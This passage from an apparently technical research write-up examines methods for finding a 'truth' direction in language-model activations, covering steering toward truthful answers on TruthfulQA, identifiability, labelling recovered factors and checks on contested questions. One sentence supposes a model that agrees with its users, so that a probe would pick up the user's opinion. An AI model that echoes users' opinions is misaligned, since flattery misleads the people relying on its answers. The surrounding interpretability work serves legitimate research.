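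The same problem affects the application by Rajendran and colleagues, which steers LLaMA 7B towards truthful answers. They average the activation differences between paired true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, arguing that anything other than truth fluctuates from pair to pair and averages out. This holds for topic and length, but if the false answer is nearly always the popular one, popular belief changes in the same direction in nearly every pair. The average then contains truth minus popular belief, much like t − b above.

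The refinement gives more weight to pairs that resemble the question being asked. It raised multiple-choice accuracy from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the plain average, 26.2% for the CCS direction and 25.8% for a random direction. It also disturbed the model's predictions more than the other methods. The gain shows that the direction affects answers on this benchmark, but not that it is specific to truth.

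*Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, uses the model's behaviour as the side information. The method sorts inputs into classes by how likely the model is to respond in a certain way, and assumes that, for every hidden concept, changing that concept alone would move some input from one class to another. On synthetic data with two or three factors, its average correlation with the true factors was between 0.89 and 0.99, against 0.60 to 0.86 for methods without the constraint. The paper also tests the method on biographies with simulated responses and applies it to refusals, where the assumption could not be verified. For truth probing, the behaviour would be the model's answers, so the method should find whatever drives those answers. In a model that agrees with its users, that would include the user's opinion.

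*Towards the Identification of Latent Structures in Language Embeddings* applies CEBRA, a contrastive method based on nonlinear ICA, to texts with emotion labels as the auxiliary variable. In preliminary experiments, runs from different random starts gave the same representation up to a linear map. This is practical evidence of identifiability, but a linear map can still mix truth with any other feature. The emotion labels also came from humans, and the equivalent for truth would be true/false labels.

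### Naming the recovered factor

Suppose a method recovers truth, popular belief, endorsement, topic and the rest, each in its own coordinate. The theorems do not fix the order of the coordinates, so we would still need to find out which one represents truth. In experiments on biographies, Joshi and colleagues chose the direction for gender by comparing every learned feature with gender labels. They also suggest adding each direction to the activations in turn and reading the text the model generates. That would work for French or politeness, which a reader recognises immediately. To recognise truth, the reader has to know which answers are correct, including on questions where truth and popular belief differ.

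Logic can determine the sign of a truth feature, meaning which end corresponds to "true". Burns and colleagues note that if two statements fall in opposite clusters, exactly one of them is true. Joining them with "and" must then give a false statement, and joining them with "or" must give a true one, so the positions of these compounds show which cluster is which. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements carry over to both kinds of compound in Llama-3.1-8B. But any coherent speaker's views obey the same rule, so it doesn't show whose views the feature represents.

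Truth may also occupy several entries. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, a probe's accuracy on a concept generally kept improving until it used about ten autoencoder features. Adding a single feature to the activations often also changed unrelated concepts, even when the features looked well separated. A researcher who picks the entry that correlates best with truth could miss much of its representation, and could not assume that changing this entry changes only truth.

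The amount of outside information needed to name the sources depends on which questions it covers. In the example with two sources, the method returns t + b and t − b with unknown signs, so adding or subtracting them could give truth, popular belief or the reverse of either. One ordinary question with a known answer settles the sign of t + b, and one misconception with a known answer settles the sign of t − b. No number of ordinary questions would settle the second sign, because t − b is far from 0 only on contested questions. The method's output can therefore be used to find the questions that would settle it.

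Real activations are noisy, so a researcher would want dozens of such answers. The final check could follow Mallen and colleagues, who scored some of their probes only on examples where the correct answer and its rival disagree. The same check on misconceptions would show whether the chosen entry represents truth or popular belief. This check requires a contested question whose answer someone can establish independently.
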